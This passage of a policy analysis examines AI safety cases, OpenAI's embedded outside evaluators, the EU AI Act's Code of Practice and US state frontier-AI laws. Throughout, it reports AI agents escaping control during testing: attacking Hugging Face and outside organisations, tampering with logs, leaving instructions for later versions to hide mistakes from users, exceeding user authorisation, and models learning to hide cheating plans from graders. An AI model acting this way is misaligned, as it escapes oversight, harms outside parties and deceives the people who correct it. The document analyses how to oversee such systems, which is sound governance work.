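The first is that training is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave. People and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI recommends hiding the model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it. If those programs marked a model down for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down its plan.

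The second claim is that a model that misbehaves anyway cannot get out. OpenAI wants to use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandboxes (the isolated environments in which it runs) and any service it could reach from inside them. The third is that monitors will notice serious misbehaviour in time. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert before a deadline, the run should pause automatically.

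These layers add less protection if they tend to fail together, just as an evaluator adds less if it overlooks the same hazards as the developer. A model that can escape may also be able to interfere with the monitors. Greenblatt reports that the agents in July tried to tamper with logs, so a good safety case would have to explain why one failure would not cause another. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them later, but this would not help if an agent wrote a false entry originally.

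### Who writes, objects and approves

A senior leader in charge of the training run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. The training team presumably writes the case, since that team has to answer objections. Another employee looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

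The dissent report has much the same purpose as the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, but its author works for the developer and may later want a promotion or a place on the training team. OpenAI also has to find people skilled enough to write a good report, and in August it broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The company called the change streamlining.

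The individual vetoes are a strength because one worried leader does not have to persuade the others. A British nuclear operator's safety committee, by contrast, can only advise. But everyone with a veto is a manager at a company that loses time and money when a run stops. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

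Outside auditors have a smaller role. They should get enough access to check that the safety case is valid, but they have no veto. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, should also be able to see the case. OpenAI should publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents and notify any affected outside organisation as soon as possible.

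OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has already introduced. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. But it states only that the board committee "may" oversee these decisions. A firmer rule would send every safety case with an unresolved dissent to that committee, since its members do not run the training.

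### How a training decision differs from a release decision

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but these took place before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for some risks, models used inside the company. The agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so limits on what customers could do would not have helped.

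A developer can test a finished model before releasing it, but at the start of a training run it has to predict what the model will be able to do. A claim that the model cannot escape may be true in the first week of training and false by the fourth. The safety case therefore needs to specify when staff will retest the partly trained model and which results would stop the run.

The safeguards also differ. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet depend on the model's alignment. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. As people start to use a model for practical work, it needs more access, so the safety case has to rely more on the model's alignment.

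Fewer people can challenge a decision to train a model than a decision to release one, because no customers have used the model and independent researchers have no public version to test. METR's confidence in its review of Claude Opus 4.6 came partly from the weeks the model had already spent in public use, a record that a training run lacks. An outsider writing a risk case against a training run would need access to the company's systems from the beginning.

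However, a developer can pause a training run without cutting off any customers. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. These measures were expensive, with the new monitoring alone adding an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. Delays also help competitors that take fewer precautions.

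OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company still hoped to train future models from the same base. Those training runs would need their own safety cases, even though OpenAI had cancelled this release.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. METR had criticised Anthropic for treating that stage as almost the only likely source of dangerous aims. A safety case that begins at reinforcement learning should at least explain what the model might already have learned in earlier training.

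Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed that developers should have to make such a case, showing that their safeguards are good enough, each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce this. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. If each developer measured its models this way, it would in practice decide for itself when it had to make a safety case.

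### The four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments, the same week California sued the company over its safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs.

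METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment late in training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, and Apollo Research will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developer. Outside evaluators have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

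OpenAI says this work complements its safety cases. None of the announced tasks is to judge a whole safety case and advise whether a training run should continue. Apollo comes closest, because it will assess a set of connected claims.

### Apollo's four claims and two reports

Apollo had tested OpenAI's models before, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it checked for deception and sabotage. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists an article in which it called for outside assessment of training runs. It will now send a team of six for four months to examine four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcement:

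- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. For the first, OpenAI will provide training data, test results, records of changes to the training, and computing power for Apollo's own experiments. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. Apollo could check whether any training task rewarded this. METR wanted the same kind of inquiry into causes after the Hugging Face attack.

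The value of the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model attempts subversion three times, and each attempt has the same independent chance of detection. If the monitors catch 90% of attempts, the chance that all three go unnoticed is 0.1% (0.1³). If they catch only 30%, it is about 34% (0.7³). A record with no detected attempts would be strong evidence in the first case but weak evidence in the second, so Apollo's second report should state how well the monitors work before citing such a record as reassurance.

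OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those of a summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers may still have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

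A stricter rule applies to information from employees. Apollo cannot publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend during training, Apollo could search the monitoring records for the gap and publish what it found. If those records were missing, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. This rule is reasonable because employees can misremember or repeat rumours. But asking would also reveal to OpenAI what somebody had said, and if only three people knew the monitor had been off, the company could probably guess who it was. It would therefore be better for Apollo to check all the records before asking.

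### Is Goodfire an evaluator or a contractor?

Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the firm's own software to analyse what happens within models. OpenAI says their main objective is monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

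That seems right for most of the job. An evaluator judges a safety case or its evidence so that others can rely on the judgement. Goodfire will mainly help the developer find and fix faults. This may make the models safer than another critical report would, and the results could become evidence in a safety case. But if Goodfire helped to correct a training run and then assured the public that the run was safe, it would be checking its own work. The offshore rules forbid verifiers of safety equipment from checking their own work.

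The newsletter relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but the firm still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because the company it assesses is also its largest possible buyer. OpenAI could avoid this problem by calling Goodfire a contractor and letting METR or Apollo check the parts of Goodfire's work that a safety case relies on.

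### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics compared OpenAI's agreements with Anthropic's terms for METR, under which METR's team has much the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. By her reading, only two of the four organisations could talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

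OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which mattered most for checking safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The company also pointed out that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

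OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting with defined questions. A team with four months to examine four claims may produce more useful results than one that can browse every internal message. AI companies also fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. But neither reason makes this employee-like access, since employees don't need the company's permission to discuss work with a colleague. The lack of an official standard is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic had published its terms a month earlier.

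thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI had acted without legal compulsion, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Because OpenAI calls this a first phase, it could still meet the pledge later. It has not given a date for doing so.

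### The three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the company had actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

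Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the researchers' allegations and said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

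The public cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential matters or harming the people involved, but the researchers may equally have done what their jobs required. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, they asked the company to keep its commitment to embedded auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, let its researchers speak openly with outside experts, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that a research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

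The approved list in Apollo's agreement partly meets the request for clear rules, because employees on it know they may talk, but it gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet. When OpenAI announced the agreements, Korbak himself called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise".

### What evaluators lose when employees are afraid

Evaluators can ask for a document only if they have some idea that it exists. Employees can tell them about abandoned experiments or monitors that kept failing, and can explain why a reassuring test result worried the people who ran the test. Von Arx likewise said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

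Fear can make evaluators much less likely to hear about problems, even if most employees are honest. Suppose five people know about a failed test, and each independently has a 40% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 92% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.6⁵). If a dismissal lowers each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 41%. If the evaluator can also speak to only one of the five, it falls to 10%. In practice, people influence one another, so everyone on a frightened team may stay silent.

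The effect does not depend on whether OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same. Some of the Boeing engineers who worked for the FAA also feared the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

OpenAI could publish its rules for speaking to evaluators and protect anyone who follows them, including employees who are not on an approved list. It could let evaluators hold confidential interviews without reporting who attended. It would still need to be free to dismiss someone who gave trade secrets to a competitor. But before dismissing an employee over contact with an evaluator, it could give its reasons in writing and let a neutral outsider examine the evidence in confidence. In the October dispute, the outsider could have told the remaining staff whether the three researchers had broken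 a clear rule, without revealing the information OpenAI wanted to protect.

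## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic invited their embedded evaluators voluntarily, but both companies also have legal duties in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk is a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them.

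Developers can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the law.

A developer that signs the Code must consider at least four risks: loss of human control; large cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates how likely and how severe each one is, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must do more before going ahead. By the time the model goes on sale in the EU, the developer must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise.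 If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

An AI developer can send its Model Report to the AI Office on the day it releases the model, and doesn't need anyone's acceptance. The AI Office may therefore find a bad argument only after people have started using the model. A British offshore operator, by contrast, sends in its safety case at least six months before operating and waits for the regulator to accept it.

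### How a Model Report compares with a safety case

The main claim in a Model Report is that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to Kelly and McDermid's recommendation to claim, modestly, that the risks are under control. A safety case would normally divide the main claim into smaller ones, for example that the model cannot help a novice find the mistake in a failed experiment. The Code does not require developers to do this, so an evaluator may have to work out which smaller claims the developer is relying on.

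The developer also writes the acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. The Code contains no common limit on risk, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator publishes numerical targets. Two developers could therefore set very different limits, and the AI Office would have to argue with each separately.

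The Code is more specific about evidence. The report must include all test results that bear on the risks, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and describe the limitations of its safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a software fault made the model fail in 10% of runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.9^5), and 50 samples would have a 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a claim depends on the model failing a test.

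The argument the Code asks for is a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. A developer could list many test results and simply assert that they are reassuring, so the AI Office would have to insist on the reasoning that connects the results to the claim that the risks are acceptable. The Code also does not require the developer to include its employees' objections, which OpenAI's proposed dissent report would record.

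The Code requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, such as the arrival of new tools that make the model more capable. Many safety cases lack such a list. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update its report. If it changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months even if neither has happened.

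### When the developer needs an outside evaluator

Before release, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code does not ban fees. A single payment to a large firm would probably not make the firm dependent, but a contract that supplied half of a small nonprofit's income probably would. The developer chooses the evaluator but must explain the choice in the Model Report.

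The evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. The developer must provide adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

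These evaluators test the model, but they do not have to read the Model Report, and nobody outside the company has to judge the whole argument before release. The report must include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether their findings influenced the decision to go ahead. It must also describe the access they had, unless the developer arranges for them to tell the AI Office directly. Telling the AI Office directly is better, because an evaluator who had too little time can say so without the developer editing the account.

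After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators more freedom than SecureBio's agreement with Anthropic, which requires Anthropic's approval to publish. But the Code does not set the same limit for reports on tests before release, where a delay could do more harm.

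### The two exemptions

A developer does not need an outside evaluator for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

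The reference model itself may never have had an outside evaluator. It can qualify if it went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or if it has been through the developer's full assessment and the AI Office has received its report. The AI Office need not have agreed with the report. But a model cannot serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

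Small improvements could also add up. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, and the developer considers each increase too small to matter, the fifth will score ten points higher than the model that outsiders last tested. The Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, but does not clearly forbid a developer from comparing each model only with the one before it. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

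The other exemption covers a developer that searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call for applications that stays open for 20 business days. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so this could happen fairly often. But the Forum's members are the developers that would use the exemption. If the AI Office kept a public register of qualified evaluators, it would be easier to check whether a developer had really searched.

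### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer wants to replace a model that outside evaluators tested last year. The new model scores 39 on a quick biology test, down from 40, and 45 on a hacking test, up from 30.

The new model may still need a biological evaluation despite its lower biology score. If it can examine photographs of failed experiments and the old model couldn't, a novice has a new way to get help, so the developer needs an outside evaluator for biological weapons. If nothing relevant has changed, the developer can use the first exemption for that risk.

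The developer cannot use that exemption for cyberattacks, because the hacking score has risen substantially, so it has to look for an evaluator. A call lasting 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, even if the developer signs a contract as soon as the call closes. A developer that first advertised two weeks before the launch would struggle to show that it had searched early.

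Now suppose the developer advertised three months ahead, and two groups applied but neither could keep the model secure. The developer may go ahead without an evaluator, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. Say its next cyber tier begins at a score of 60 and it normally uses a safety margin of 10 points, so it treats any model that scores 50 or more as having reached the tier. The new model scores 45, which is below that cut-off. If the developer doubles the margin to 20 points, the cut-off drops to 40, and it has to add the next tier's safeguards or delay the release. If it widens the margin only to 12 points, the cut-off is 48 and it can release the model as planned. The Code gives no figure, so the developer decides how much the missing evaluation should count.

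### The AI Office as evaluator

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

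Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient. It can also appoint independent experts to do this. The developer would not choose or pay these experts directly, which avoids the problem that corrupted audits in Gujarat. Unlike the British and American institutes, the AI Office does not need the developer's agreement to test a model.

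It does need equipment and staff. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German site Heise, says the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. In a July 2025 statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They urged the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as Britain's institute had done.

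The drafters had written the chapter for about five to 15 developers. Even with 100 people, the safety unit would have only seven to 20 per developer, and those staff would also have to handle incidents and compliance disputes. Britain's nuclear regulator employs more than 600. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, so that staff would not be spread across many models that posed little danger.

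### The scientific panel and its alerts

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the AI Office on testing methods and on which models carry systemic risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. These rules would not stop a member from hoping to work for a developer afterwards.

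The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may then investigate, but does not have to act. This gives outsiders a formal way to challenge a developer's claims, somewhat like the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed. But panel members may never learn of failed tests inside a company, so the lack of an alert is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

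### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first information requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

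Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and they must include a warning of possible fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. But according to Mätzler, these requests were headed "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems built on models, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The heading may therefore make developers think they have more choice than they do.

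Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their agents broke into outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the requests had covered "external evaluation". An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation could only have asked again, but the AI Office can evaluate the models or fine the companies.

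Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because the agents attacked during the companies' own tests and the Act mainly regulates models on the European market (see also Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). But both companies signed the Code, which covers a model's development as well as its sale. Signatories promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the Act does not cover a model before its release, the AI Office may have trouble enforcing those promises before then.

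### How OpenAI says it complies

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary of the risk policy it gives the AI Office. It also covers OpenAI's duties under Californian law. The framework makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for following the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not mention that board having a veto over releases.

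OpenAI has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is sensible because, if OpenAI compared each model with the latest rival products, the models could all become more dangerous together without any of them appearing to add much risk. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having done so, which is one way to provide the safety margin that the Code requires.

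In the framework, OpenAI promises to document why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion, as a Model Report must. The framework is weaker on manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI lists no tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. The unpublished version of the framework may contain tiers for manipulation, and the AI Office can check.

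OpenAI also says that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Code requires it to use independent evaluators unless an exemption applies. OpenAI may intend to follow the stricter rule, but a reader of the framework could not tell when it would consider itself exempt. OpenAI could easily add a list of recent models, with the evaluator or the exemption it used for each risk.

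### Who signed, and the objections

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, and the September 2026 list does not include Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny is reasonable for a developer that submits thorough reports, but it would be a mistake to grant it merely for signing.

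Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but companies can refuse and comply in another way, as Meta has chosen to do. Meta's concern about uncertainty is reasonable, since words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" don't tell developers exactly what the AI Office will accept. More exact rules would help, but they would give developers less freedom and might soon be outdated because testing methods change quickly.

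People who want stricter oversight have the opposite complaint. The Code's first draft called for independent experts to test these models before deployment, and The Decoder reports that the draft named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final version no longer mentions the AI Office as a tester and adds the exemptions. Koivula and Tlaie's worry that evaluators depend on developers for money also applies, because the Code calls for developers to find evaluators but sets up no common fund to pay them.

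A defender of the Code could argue that a strict rule would have blocked releases whenever there were too few qualified evaluators, and that the AI Office can now test models itself. The shortage of evaluators was a good reason for an exemption in 2025, but it will become a weaker one as the supply of evaluators grows. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A review in 2027 could end the exemption for the largest developers, which can afford to book evaluators months ahead.

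## American state laws and the White House Accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI before the US Congress has. The laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test exempts startups from these duties, but it would also exempt a well-funded company that had built a very capable model and not yet sold anything.

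### Published frameworks in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

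An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, according to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's legislators removed a similar audit requirement from their own bill.

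New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of harm, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. In its framework, a developer must describe in detail how it uses outsiders to assess such risks and the safeguards against them.

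The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers normally have to send it a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's freedom of information law. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The office divides its costs among the large developers, which makes this a compulsory version of the voluntary levy that Koivula and Tlaie wanted, except that the money pays for the office rather than for evaluators.

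MultiState notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could use this power to make developers disclose how long each evaluator had with a model, what access the evaluator received and who paid. Readers would learn much more from those facts than from a statement that an outside evaluator took part.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois kept the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0 (Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

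Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must also explain the auditor's methods, name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case would have looked much weaker if it had been required to include a list of the documents behind it.

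The auditor is not allowed to have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft. But the developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, as the factories in Gujarat did with theirs. Illinois at least lets officials read the full report.

The table sets the Illinois law beside the others, including two California laws on evaluators that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026.

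| Law | What an outsider examines | Who appoints and pays | Who sees the results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer | The public gets the developer's summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer | The public gets the developer's summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
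| SB 315, Illinois | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | The developer | The attorney general and the emergency management agency can read the report; the public gets a summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 813, California | Risks from an AI system, if its developer asks | The developer, at market rates | No rule | The verifier can lose state recognition |
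| AB 1405, California | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company | The audited company | The auditor can lose its registration |

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. A developer that broke several rules could face several fines, and the publicity might cost it more than any of them. Even so, a company that expected to lose $50 million by delaying a release would save money by breaking the rule and paying the fine.

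The Illinois and New York laws also remove a possible excuse for keeping evaluators away from unreleased models. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, giving a model to an outsider mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let an evaluator test a model early without triggering the duties that come with a release.

### A framework is not a safety case

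None of these laws requires a safety case. A framework describes how a developer handles all its models, while a safety case argues that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. The risk summaries that developers publish with each model come closer to a safety case, but developers do not have to explain in them why the results make the remaining risk acceptable. The EU's Code requires that explanation in the Model Report.

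Suppose a developer commits in its framework to give every new model a written biology quiz and to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 50. A new model scores 40, and the developer releases it. An Illinois auditor can confirm that staff ran the quiz, recorded the score honestly and got approval from the right manager. The developer could pass all these checks even if the model can look at photographs of a failed experiment and tell a novice what went wrong. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to concern compliance, so the report might not mention this ability.

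Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a move from documents written by developers to independent verification. The auditor verifies the developer's conduct, but does not have to verify that this conduct is enough to make the model safe.

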